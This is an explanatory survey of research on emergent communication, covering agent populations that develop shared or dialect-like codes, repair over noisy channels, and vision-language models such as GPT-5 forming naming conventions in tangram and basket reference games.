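Each picture shows one small object in one of eight shapes and one of seven colours. A program cuts the picture in two at random and gives each agent one part. In 82% to 84% of pictures, only one agent can see the object. Both agents have to pick the right caption, such as "there is a blue square", from a list of ten.

Each agent guesses once before communicating. Then, in random order, each agent sends the other one eight-bit message, and both guess again. They succeed only if both final guesses are right. The roles are equal, but in most rounds only one agent has anything to report about the object, and which agent that is varies by round.

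As in the animal game, the agents start with pretrained image and word features, and the right caption corrects their guesses during training. The messages have no such correction and improve by REINFORCE. Graesser and colleagues found that the choice of reward made a large difference. Agents did much better when each was rewarded for its partner's final guess as well as its own, and better still when the reward depended on how much both guesses improved:

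$$r = (a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2).$$

Here $b_1$ is 1 if the first agent's guess before communication was right and 0 if it was wrong, $a_1$ is the same score for its final guess, and $b_2$ and $a_2$ are the second agent's scores. Suppose the first agent sees the object and is right both times, while the second is wrong at first and right afterwards. The reward is $(1-1)+(1-0)=1$. If the second agent's first guess had been right by luck, the reward would have been 0, although both agents finished with the right answer.

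Graesser and colleagues describe this reward as a way to encourage the agents to rely on communication. Subtracting the first guesses does not change which messages earn the most on average, because no message can affect a guess made before it. Like the baselines in the animal game, the subtraction removes luck unrelated to the messages, so the agents learn from a clearer signal.

### Two agents, two codes

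To test whether two agents shared a code, the researchers paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. An agent that can interpret its own messages should do well with its copy. Agents that had trained as a pair often succeeded with each other, but their success rate fell to 10% with their copies.

That is lower than one would expect from agents that ignored the messages. In about 17% of pictures, both agents see part of the object and may recognise it. In the other 83%, the agent that sees nothing still has a one in ten chance of picking the right caption. Ignoring the messages could therefore give a score of about 25%, so the agents may have been misled by their own messages.

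The failure makes sense, because the pair needs two codes and nothing forces them to match. Suppose A sends 0 for red and 1 for blue, while B sends 1 for red and 0 for blue. Each can learn to interpret the other. A never has to understand 0 as "red", because B never uses it that way.

With a third agent, C gets messages from both A and B, and nothing in them identifies the sender. If 0 means red from A and blue from B, C will misread one of them. A and B therefore need compatible codes, as do the other two pairs for the same reason. Compatible codes need not be identical, since 256 possible messages leave room for A and B to use different ones for red. But in groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with each other, so they had evidently learned to understand the messages they sent.

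Graesser and colleagues conclude that a shared language emerges "if and only if" there are more than two users. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, found the same contrast in a very different game. Two agents on a small grid must pick up the more valuable of two items at the same moment. Each sees the value of only one item and sends one of four symbols at every step.

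| Training | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| Two agents that also practise with their copies | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The last row shows that the "only if" is too strong. Two agents can develop a common code if their training sometimes requires them to understand their own messages. Adding a third agent also produces a common code, without this training.

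In Graesser and colleagues' game, each agent needed between 150,000 and 200,000 plays before the average pair succeeded 75% of the time, regardless of group size. If agents had been learning a separate code for each partner, they should have needed more plays in larger groups.

### When groups meet

Graesser and colleagues next trained two groups of ten separately, so that each developed its own protocol, and then let some members of one group play with members of the other. They varied how many of the 100 possible cross-group pairs played together. In the runs below, cross-group rounds were twice as frequent as rounds within a group, and the success rates are averages over all cross-group pairs after 200,000 plays:

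| Chance that a cross-group pair plays together | Success between the groups |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42.1% |
| 15% | 51.1% |
| 20% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 66.3% |

Adding links beyond 20% brought almost no improvement. Success also depended on how often the linked pairs played. It was 52.4% with the same 20% of links but only half as many rounds between groups as within them.

The researchers emphasise that the common protocol reached agents that had never played with anyone from the other group. If each link was drawn independently with a 20% chance, an agent would have no link to any of the ten members of the other group with probability $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$, so there would have been only about two such agents in twenty. The better evidence is that most cross-group pairs had never played together and could still communicate.

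To find out where the common protocol came from, the researchers saved copies of the agents from before the groups met and paired them with agents from afterwards. When one group was clearly larger, its old agents still played almost perfectly, while the smaller group's did little better than chance, which means the smaller group had given up its protocol. When the groups were equal or nearly equal in size, the old agents from both did about equally well and clearly better than chance, so the final protocol seems to have combined the two.

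The majority's advantage may come from how often each agent plays across groups. Every cross-group round pairs one agent from each side, so if ten agents meet three, each member of the smaller group plays more than three times as many of these rounds as each member of the larger one. The smaller group therefore has more reason to adapt.

### Is the mixed protocol like a creole?

Graesser and colleagues compare the mixed protocol to a creole, a language that develops within a few generations among people who have no common first language. They report that the protocol became less complex, which agrees with linguists who regard creoles as simplified.

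Their measure of complexity is the entropy of the messages. It fell whenever two groups met, and fell further when ten agents met nine or ten others than when they met three or four.

Linguists usually mean something other than entropy by complexity. *Adult Learning and Language Simplification* lists its typical signs as including irregular forms, opaque forms and suppletion, in which one word has unrelated forms, such as "go" and "went". Always using "went" for the past tense adds no entropy, because the choice is certain, but the form makes English harder to learn. If a speaker alternates between "sofa" and "couch", entropy rises but the grammar is no more complex. *Contact and complexity in English varieties* (2026) notes that complexity has no uniform definition, so entropy is a legitimate choice, but a fall in entropy need not be simplification in the linguists' usual sense.

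The fall may also have been due more to group size than to contact. Combining ten agents with ten others makes a group of twenty, while combining ten with three makes only thirteen. In *NeLLCom-X* (2024), a study of neural agents that start from an artificial language, average entropy was lower in groups of 8 and 20 than in groups of 2 and 4, although no separate communities had met. Comparing the results with those of a single group of twenty trained for just as long would help separate the two explanations.

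The evidence about human languages is also disputed. *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact* describes research linking more contact between communities to more regular and transparent languages. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023) argue against this link in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*. In *Birth of a contact language did not favor simplification* (2019), Meakins, Hua and colleagues followed the mixing of Gurindji, an Australian language, with Kriol over three generations. They coded the speech of 78 people for 120 features and found no preference for simpler variants. Speakers were more likely to adopt complex Kriol variants over simpler Gurindji ones.

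Linguists disagree about whether creoles are a special kind of language. Blasi, Michaelis and Haspelmath (2017), in *Grammars are robustly transmitted even during the emergence of creole languages*, compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages. They could explain the features creoles share by ancestry and contact, because Western European and West African languages are over-represented among the creoles' source languages. Bakker (2026), in *Neo-uniformitarianism and creole languages*, argues that this study has major flaws and that unusual historical events produce unusual languages.

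Bakker points to the forced displacement and forced labour in which creoles arose. Nothing in the agents' world corresponds to this, since they share every reward and neither group has power over the other. The experiment shows that two arbitrary codes can merge when equally large groups have to cooperate, but it gives little reason to prefer one account of creoles over another.

### Chains of groups

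The comparison with dialects is more convincing. Graesser and colleagues arranged five groups of five agents in a chain and let each group play only with its neighbours. Afterwards, agents from adjacent groups understood each other almost as well as agents from the same group. Understanding fell quickly with distance along the chain, and agents from the two ends could barely communicate. The researchers liken this to the Scandinavian languages, where neighbouring varieties are often mutually intelligible but distant ones are not.

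They then connected all five groups directly, and every pair came to understand each other well. This is a good control because it shows that the pattern came from how the groups were arranged. Doubling the size of the middle group brought the three central groups closer together but worsened communication between the most distant groups.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found a similar gradient in a ring of fifteen agents, where each trained with its two neighbours and no other members of the ring. Success fell gradually as the distance between paired agents grew, provided the agents had also trained with copies of themselves. Without that training, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never trained with more than those of its own partner.

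Graesser and colleagues first concluded from such results that intricate properties of language evolution do not require complex evolved abilities. In the version published that November, Harding Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) limited the claim to "at least some" of these properties. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since a dialect chain needs only agents that adapt to their neighbours.

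#### Strangers who can draw

Groups of agents that have never met have no reason to choose the same arbitrary symbols. A drawing is less arbitrary because it can resemble the thing it stands for. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether this resemblance lets agents from separate groups understand each other. The sender draws straight lines, and the receiver uses the drawing to choose among ten pictures. The sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of thing.

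Kim trained 16 separate groups at each size and stopped when their members understood each other equally well. With handwritten digits, agents that had trained alone, playing both roles, succeeded with strangers in 22.9% of rounds (chance is 10%). Agents from groups of 256 succeeded with strangers in 89.8%, close to the 95% they achieved within their own group. With small photographs of animals and vehicles, the success rate with strangers rose from 15.7% for agents trained alone to 46.0% for agents from groups of 64, which achieved 60% within their own group.

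Agents from larger groups also drew pictures that were more similar to the target on two measures, and the agents with the most similar drawings tended to communicate best with strangers. The drawings still looked very abstract to humans. Training one receiver with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, helped much less than training many senders with many receivers.

Large groups have helped less consistently when agents use symbols. Galke and colleagues describe experiments in which population size alone did not make the agents' codes easier to learn or better at generalising.

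### A receiver that can answer back

Graesser and colleagues' agents sent one message each, and every message arrived intact. People often mishear or misunderstand each other, and they deal with it through what linguists call conversational repair, such as asking "Huh?" or "Do you mean the blue one?". *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people initiated repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

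Nikolaus gave agents a reason to develop something similar. In the basic game, objects have four attributes with four possible values each, which makes 256 objects, a tenth of them kept for testing. The sender describes the target in ten symbols, each 0 or 1, and the receiver chooses between the target and one distractor. The channel randomly replaces some symbols with a marker, so the receiver can tell which ones are missing.

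After every symbol, the receiver sends back one bit, which always arrives intact. The sender uses this bit when choosing its next symbol. For comparison, Nikolaus trained other pairs on the same noisy game without replies.

#### What the replies were worth

Both kinds of pair were nearly perfect on the unseen objects without noise, but the pairs with replies did better at every noise level. Their advantage was largest when the channel destroyed 70% of the symbols on average, and it shrank at 90%.

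Noise was harder to handle when the receiver could not see which symbols had been corrupted. Nikolaus also tried a channel that replaced symbols with other symbols instead of a marker, which is more like mishearing a word than missing it. With 70% noise, average accuracy was 0.70 on this channel and 0.89 with the marker. Replies still helped, but they did not fully make up for the noise.

Replies could help more than a longer message. At 70% noise, pairs in which the sender had ten symbols and the receiver could reply did better than pairs in which the sender had twenty symbols and got no replies. Both kinds of pair exchanged twenty symbols in total, because the receiver's replies added ten bits, but the channel never damaged those bits. The advantage shrank with very long messages, presumably because the sender could then repeat everything.

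Nikolaus repeated the experiment with photographs, in which the receiver had to pick the right object from up to eleven in the same scene. Replies helped there too, and again they helped most at about 70% noise.

#### Did the receiver ask for clarification?

Nikolaus examined the messages of a pair trained with 50% noise. Early in the message, the receiver tended to repeat the symbol it had just received. Its one-bit replies were also related to the properties of the two candidates, which only the receiver could see. The replies had almost no correlation with whether the previous symbol had gone missing, although reporting a missing symbol would be the obvious use of a reply.

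Nikolaus concludes that the replies were not simple requests for clarification, but they may still have helped the sender detect losses. Suppose the receiver repeats each symbol that arrives and replies at random when one is missing. The reply alone then carries no information about the noise, but if the sender sent 1 and gets back 0, its symbol must have been lost. One could test this by checking whether the sender repeats a symbol more often after such a mismatch.

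Information about the candidates would instead help the sender choose what to describe. If the target and distractor differ only in colour, a receiver that can convey this saves the sender from describing the shape. Such a message is closer to a question than to a repair, and it helps most when few symbols get through.

In a further experiment, Nikolaus trained receivers to report symbols lost to noise. The receivers learned to do this, and these pairs did better than pairs without replies, but worse than pairs that had developed their own use for the one-bit reply channel.

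The sender's messages scored lower on topographic similarity when the receiver could reply. Nikolaus suggests that their meaning came to depend more on the surrounding exchange, as in *Guess Who?* and Task & Talk. The agents were no worse at describing unseen objects, which adds to the doubts about whether topographic similarity indicates how well a code works.

#### Coping without a reply

A sender can also prepare for noise by repeating information. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained agents on ImageNet photographs, using messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The receiver could not reply, and the sender learned only whether the guess was right.

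With 4,096 candidates and no noise, agents trained on a clean channel and agents trained on a noisy one both found 97% of the targets. When the channel hid each symbol with a probability of one half, agents trained on a clean channel found 6%, while those trained with that level of noise found 68%. Training with noise had led these agents to spread the information across the message.

Vital and colleagues object that Nikolaus's receiver can send only one bit at a time and replies after every symbol, unlike a speaker taking turns in conversation. Replies carry no penalty in Nikolaus's game, so the receiver never has to decide whether something is worth asking. Vital and colleagues propose a game in which agents could add redundancy in advance or accept a penalty for another round of communication.

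### Hearing a sound and seeing a picture

Giving the two agents different kinds of input can also hinder communication. Pitzer and Mihai tested this with a version of the animal game in which the sender hears a sound and the receiver sees pictures. They compared these pairs with pairs in which both agents heard sounds.

The pictures in their main dataset show circles, squares, triangles, hearts, stars and hexagons. Shapes have no natural sound, so the researchers gave each one its own artificial waveform and varied the pitch and loudness at random. A second dataset paired photographs with everyday sounds, such as photographs of wolves with the sound of dogs barking. The conversations and training largely follow those of the animal game.

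The researchers varied the length of the messages and recorded the best test accuracy for each length. The last two columns give the receiver's uncertainty about its choice, measured as entropy:

| Bits per message | Accuracy, sound to picture | Accuracy, sound to sound | Uncertainty, sound to picture | Uncertainty, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 70% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
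| 10 | 81% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 85% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Pitzer and Mihai conclude that agents with different senses need to exchange more information. The accuracy figures support this mainly at 5 bits, where the gap is 17 points, compared with two points or less at every other length. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since the sound-only pair did worse with 10 bits than with 5, even though a longer message can carry everything a shorter one can. The uncertainty figures are more consistent, since the receiver that saw pictures was less sure of its choice at every length.

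Five bits were in principle enough for either pair, because they allow 32 messages and the agents had only six classes to distinguish. The difficulty at this length was therefore probably in learning a reliable code.

The sender's messages were consistent within each class, but they had little or no correlation with the receiver's messages about the same class. Graesser and colleagues' experiments with pairs suggest that this is because two agents on their own don't need to use the same code in both directions. The agents here also had different jobs.

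#### Flipping bits

Pitzer and Mihai changed individual bits in the sender's messages before they reached the receiver, to find out how the messages carried meaning. They used ten-bit messages and allowed only one exchange. They called a bit constant if it had the same value in more than 90% of messages, and variable otherwise.

Flipping variable bits made little difference, while flipping constant bits sharply reduced accuracy. For hearts, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 cut accuracy to about 16%, the level of random guessing. But that bit was normally 0 for the other classes too, so a 0 there could not mean "heart". Pitzer and Mihai conclude that the effect of a bit depends on the pattern around it.

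The code for dresses and suits in which 1 means red after A but blue after B works the same way. But in a compositional code, flipping the colour bit would change only the colour, whatever the other bits were.

The flipping test has a weakness that Lowe and colleagues had already pointed out for blank messages. If the last bit is almost always 0, the receiver has rarely encountered a message ending in 1 and may fail only because the message is unfamiliar. A safer test would combine parts of messages the sender uses, such as the first half of its message for a heart and the second half of its message for a star.

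The agents also had little need for a compositional code. They had to identify one of six shapes, regardless of its colour, size or position, and six unrelated code words are enough for that. The absence of a compositional code is therefore weak evidence about what agents with different senses could develop.

The variable bits had some structure. Messages for low-pitched sounds tended to resemble each other, even though pitch did not help to identify the shape and the receiver could not hear it. Flipping the variable bits reduced performance more when the receiver also worked with sounds. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that these bits carry fine details of the sound, which a receiver that sees pictures is less able to use.

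### Learning to talk to someone new

Pitzer and Mihai then took a sender that had trained with a picture receiver and paired it with a sound receiver from another pair. After some joint retraining, they tested the sender with both its new partner and its old one:

| Passes of retraining (epochs) | Old partner, sees pictures | New partner, hears sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
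| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

Although both agents in the new pair now worked with the same kind of input, they did no better than chance at first because they had no common code.

The first two passes raised the new partner's accuracy by 44 points and lowered the old partner's by only half a point. The sender's code had therefore changed very little, and most of this early progress probably came from the new receiver learning to interpret it. Later, the sender's code shifted towards the new partner, and the old partner, which was not retrained, gradually became less accurate. Retraining with one of the two agents fixed would show how much each contributed.

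Graesser and colleagues' experiments with groups of agents suggest that the sender could avoid the loss by alternating between both partners during retraining, since any change that confused the old partner would reduce the sender's reward.

### When one message is enough

Pitzer and Mihai limited the bit-flipping test to one exchange because the first message already carried enough information for high accuracy. Ten bits are more than enough to distinguish six classes. The agents could therefore have reached high accuracy without a conversation, even though the game allowed ten exchanges and the receiver replied.

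The results with 1-bit messages are more informative, because those agents needed a conversation to do well. One bit can divide six classes into only two groups, so a receiver that gets one message can be right about at most two classes, or 33%. A second exchange could have doubled this if the sender had used its second bit to divide the classes differently, since two bits can distinguish four classes. The pairs had up to ten exchanges but gained almost nothing from them, reaching 34% and 36%. In the animal game, by contrast, agents with 2-bit messages scored higher than a single message would allow.

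A reply channel and a long exchange are therefore poor evidence of dialogue. It is better evidence if the agents score higher than the best possible one-way message would allow, or if removing the replies lowers their score, as in Nikolaus's noisy game.

One result from the partner swap hints that replies can be useful. With 15 passes of retraining, the new partner's accuracy rose sharply after the first exchange, while the old partner's stayed roughly level. With 100 passes, the jump disappeared and the new partner did well from the first message. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that, in the 15-pass case, the receiver's first reply may have helped the sender recognise which partner it had and adjust its code. Giving the sender the old partner's replies while it plays with the new one would test this.

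## Pretrained vision-language models play the game, 2024 to 2026

In the games described so far, most agents either invented their symbols or trained on a reward that reshaped their English. From 2024, researchers also gave the game to large pretrained vision-language models, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, and mostly left their weights unchanged. These models can already match the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, so finding a dog among ten photographs doesn't require a new code. The experiments test whether models can adapt their existing language to a task and a partner, for example by settling on a short name for a shape that has none. A model with fixed weights can do this only through its prompt, which contains the instructions, the pictures and the conversation so far.

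### How people settle on a name

The usual human benchmark is an experiment from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat with a screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes. The figures may resemble people or animals but have no agreed names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they needed. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992).

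At first, a director may need a whole sentence to describe a figure as someone skating with one leg stretched out behind. Once the matcher has found the figure, "the ice skater" is enough. Psychologists call this agreement on how to describe the figure a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to the two people who made it, so a newcomer may not know which figure they mean.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that speakers and listeners establish references together. The speaker presents a phrase, and the listener accepts it by saying "yes" or letting the conversation continue. If the listener doesn't accept it, the two repair, expand or replace the phrase until they agree. They try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker may start with an inadequate phrase, such as "what's-his-name", and count on the listener to help.

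*Characterizing the dynamics of learning* (2019) adds evidence from more than 15,000 utterances in games of this kind. Different pairs settled on very different labels, but each pair's labels were efficient and stable. Words that distinguished one figure from the others at the start were more likely to survive to the last round.

### Ten pictures and one word

One way to make a model adapt its language is to restrict the length of its messages. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, showed a sender and a receiver the same ten pictures in different orders and limited the number of words in the sender's description. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral-12B on flags, everyday photographs and computer-drawn scenes of geometric objects. Each percentage is the success rate over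 300 rounds, with chance at 10%:

| Pictures | Word limit | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | Maverick | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1 | 78% | 70% | 67% | 9% |
| Flags | 5 | 94% | 73% | 84% | 11% |
| Flags | 100 | 97% | 72% | 87% | 4% |
| Photographs | 1 | 91% | 82% | 79% | 14% |
| Photographs | 5 | 92% | 88% | 83% | 12% |
| Photographs | 100 | 100% | 83% | 85% | 17% |
| Geometric scenes | 1 | 50% | 51% | 54% | 11% |
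| Geometric scenes | 5 | 88% | 62% | 74% | 11% |
| Geometric scenes | 100 | 95% | 63% | 84% | 14% |

One word was usually enough for photographs, where a noun such as "surfer" may fit only one candidate. Single words worked less well for scenes of cubes and cylinders, which differ in details that no single English word covers. Longer descriptions helped GPT-4o and Maverick with every kind of picture. Qwen2-VL gained much less, and its accuracy on photographs fell from 88% to 83% when the description limit rose from 5 words to 100.

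With only one word, some models made words up, although nobody had asked them to. The next table gives the share of words that were new:

| Pictures | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | Maverick | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 46% | 0% | 22% | 75% |
| Photographs | 14% | 0% | 5% | 62% |
| Geometric scenes | 64% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Some of the words GPT-4o invented, such as "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", join two English words, so a receiver that sees the pictures can easily interpret them. Others, such as "Varok" and "Zylo", offer few clues to their meaning. The researchers tested whether a word was new by checking it against a dictionary database and a large vocabulary list, so both kinds counted as new.

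Pixtral coined the most words for flags and photographs, but its success rate with one-word descriptions was at or close to chance. Qwen2-VL coined none and did as well as GPT-4o on the geometric scenes. When descriptions could be up to two words long, the models coined almost no words. Pixtral's difficulty was partly in describing the pictures, since it found 40% of the flags when it received five-word descriptions from GPT-4o.

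#### A compact code on request

Carmeli and colleagues told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for a set of ten pictures before describing one of them. When the pictures were flags and the descriptions were about ten characters long, the guesser picked the right flag in 89% of rounds with the invented language, compared with 79% with ordinary English. The invented language also did better than English on photographs. Some of the languages models invented in these experiments were hard for outsiders to read.

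GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for ten pictures, so most were probably close to a list with one name per picture. In one dictionary, "Lionblade" meant a lion holding a sword and "Twinstar" meant two green stars on a striped background. Occasionally, GPT-4o used some entries to define another. It defined "snarp" as a "zorp" (a matte cylinder) close to a "plok" (a small cube).

In the flag example, the receiver also got the sender's dictionary. If the receiver also had the dictionary for the 89% result, most of the information the sender communicated was outside the ten characters. Two players who share a list of ten names could number the entries and send a single digit. The result shows that GPT-4o can design and apply a code when told to, which is different from two partners arriving at one through use.

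### Tangrams again and again

Each of Carmeli and colleagues' rounds was independent, whereas the students of 1986 could build on what had worked in earlier rounds. Vision-language models at first made little use of earlier rounds. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues report in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) that Hua and Artzi found in 2024 that even highly capable models kept giving detailed descriptions after these were no longer useful, unless the prompt pushed them hard to be brief.

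In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of agents built on five vision-language models stayed between 10% and 30%. The agents had the full conversation and reports on their accuracy. Their directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, so the agents may have struggled to match descriptions to figures.

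GPT-5 did far better in a tangram game by Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. The partners went through the same ten figures five times and swapped roles after every figure. The matcher could only choose a figure, without replying, and then both partners learned which one was right. Two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each played together:

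| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end | Words at first | Words at the end | Word overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 | About 0.86 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | – | 30 | 0.30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started at only 56%, so being the same model did not give them a shared code from the start. They reached 86% on the second pass, which suggests that they used the earlier rounds. If the director repeated nearly the same 56 words, the matcher may simply have looked for them in the transcript and chosen the figure that was right last time.

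The overlap figures need some care because the measure penalises people for shortening their descriptions and favours a model that repeats itself in full. Jones and colleagues divide the number of words that two successive descriptions share by the number of different words in both together. If "leaping dancer with pointed foot" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is only 2/5, or 0.4, even though the second description adds no words.

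People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. A second model, GPT-5-mini, classified 68% of the descriptions in human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% of those in GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 mostly described the arrangement of triangles and squares, either alone or together with an analogy. When GPT-5 directed a person, it was no more likely to reuse its wording after a success than after a failure.

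In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Mixed pairs then used about as many words as human pairs and were more accurate than with the original prompt, but they still did clearly worse than two people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and highly accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need both short descriptions and similar ways of interpreting the figures. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure how either partner interpreted the figures.

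### People and models in both roles

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) restored the free conversation of the 1986 experiment in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, published at the ACL computational linguistics conference. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds by text chat, producing 356 dialogues. The director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a target order, and the matcher had the same pictures plus a few extras. In each pair, GPT-5.2 took one role, both or neither, with its optional reasoning turned off so it would reply quickly.

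| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in description words per round | Overlap with previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −37 | Above 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | No clear change | At least 60% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change | −32 | Low |
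| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −37 | Fell sharply |

The word counts cover the descriptions of all 12 baskets and leave out words such as "the". Overlap is the share of words in a description that the director had already used for that basket in the previous round, so shortening a description does not reduce it.

Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more efficient. The GPT-5.2 pairs used about 450 description words in every round, or roughly 37 per basket, and repeated most of them each time. Their matchers often repeated the description too, where a person would type "got it". Pairs with a human director and a GPT-5.2 matcher needed the most words and turns.

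People who followed GPT-5.2's directions had the worst results. Their accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round, a rate that would take it from 85% to about 40% by the fourth round. GPT-5.2 kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or described one that the matcher had already placed. A director who loses track of the target causes errors even when the partners have agreed on names, so the length and wording of the descriptions are better evidence of failure to adapt than the fall in accuracy.

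In a small follow-up, Zeng and colleagues ran one or two more games between copies of GPT-5.2 at each of three higher reasoning settings. In the fourth round, these pairs placed between 92% and 100% of the baskets correctly, compared with 77% in the main experiment. Accuracy did not rise steadily, so the researchers saw no sign of common ground. But it did not fall sharply either, which again suggests that turning reasoning off may have caused part of the original decline.

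Pairs of different models had more trouble. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a final score of 8% when GPT-5.2 directed and 63% when Claude did. Each arrangement was played at most twice, which is too few games to rank the models, but the results suggest that two copies of one model have an advantage.

#### What a prompt changes

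In earlier studies, copies of GPT-5 improved with practice on tangrams, while copies of GPT-5.2 got worse on baskets. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. The team, which included researchers from both studies, ran 40 new basket games of five rounds each. In each game, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, then the latest model, played with a copy of itself. One prompt gave general advice to be informative but concise. The other told the director to make descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to shorten them over the rounds.

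With the general advice, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and these counts fell only modestly over the game. With the explicit prompt, the averages were 63% and 76% lower, at about 465 and 173 words. Under that prompt, GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in 59 words in the first round and 33 in the fifth, or fewer than three words per basket, using labels such as "bunny red eye". Its fifth-round accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions but finished at 92.5%. Some labels, such as "dark round basket", were stable but fitted more than one candidate.

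The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the reply format and when to ask for confirmation, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-5.5 could find short names and keep using them, but did not when given only general advice.

Accuracy was high with both prompts, without the steep decline seen in the earlier basket study. One possible reason is that Zeng, Paige and colleagues kept the pictures from previous rounds in the prompt, whereas the earlier study kept only the text. A model could therefore check which basket an earlier description had referred to. The researchers had also corrected parts of the program, so it isn't certain that the pictures caused the improvement.

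The experiments with repeated games go only up to GPT-5.5 and the first half of 2026. Newer models may shorten their descriptions without being told to.

### The same words with a stranger

Two partners can use the same words without having agreed on them, and copies of one model may do so because they learned from the same text. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this by creating artificial pairs from players in different games. They matched rounds in which two real pairs had described the same tangram at about the same point in their games, then compared the wording as if the players had been partners. Shared history can't explain any overlap in these artificial pairs.

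The researchers compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. In the real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a phrase that both partners used for the figures, but such turns were rare in the artificial human pairs. For GPT-5, the proportion was 98% in both real and artificial pairs. The GPT-5 agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, so they did not need phrases specific to one pair.

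This is a valuable control, but the measure could hardly have shown a difference. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people, and two descriptions as long as GPT-5's will nearly always share some phrase, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The GPT-5 agents also had less practice. They referred to each figure 1.7 times on average, while people did so 3.9 times, because the agents' games ended whenever the director gave away the label that identified the target.

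Near the end of their games, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90%. Like the human players, GPT-5 had no length limit and received no reward for brevity.

The rise from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game suggests that GPT-5 can benefit from a shared history even when it would use much the same wording with a stranger. Replacing the matcher halfway through a game with one from another pair would test this directly. If the benefit depends on the pair's own history, accuracy should drop, as it did when Pitzer and Mihai gave their sender a new partner.

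### A reward for being understood in few words

None of these games gives a model a reason to be brief. A successful 56-word description scores as well as a successful six-word one, and models don't experience the effort that speaking takes for people. Vaduguru and colleagues added a penalty during training to represent this effort.

The simulated games paired a speaker with a listener, both built on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Each game had four pictures, and each picture was the target five times. Each time, the speaker produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed from each one. The program then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed.

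Suppose the four descriptions have nine, five, three and one words, and the listener finds the target from all but the last. The speaker learns to prefer the three-word description to the two longer ones because it is shorter, and to the one-word description because that one failed.

The speaker's descriptions get shorter as the game goes on because shorter descriptions tend to work once the listener has the history of earlier rounds. A phrase such as "triangle tail" may fail in the first round and work in the third, because the listener has since seen which figure the speaker used it for. The training doesn't directly reward this shortening, since it never compares a description with those from earlier rounds.

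The trained speakers then played with people. Over a game with photographs, message length fell by 41% while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, length fell by 29% and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people responded to descriptions 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams. The speakers dropped unhelpful words, such as "kites" when more than one picture showed kites.

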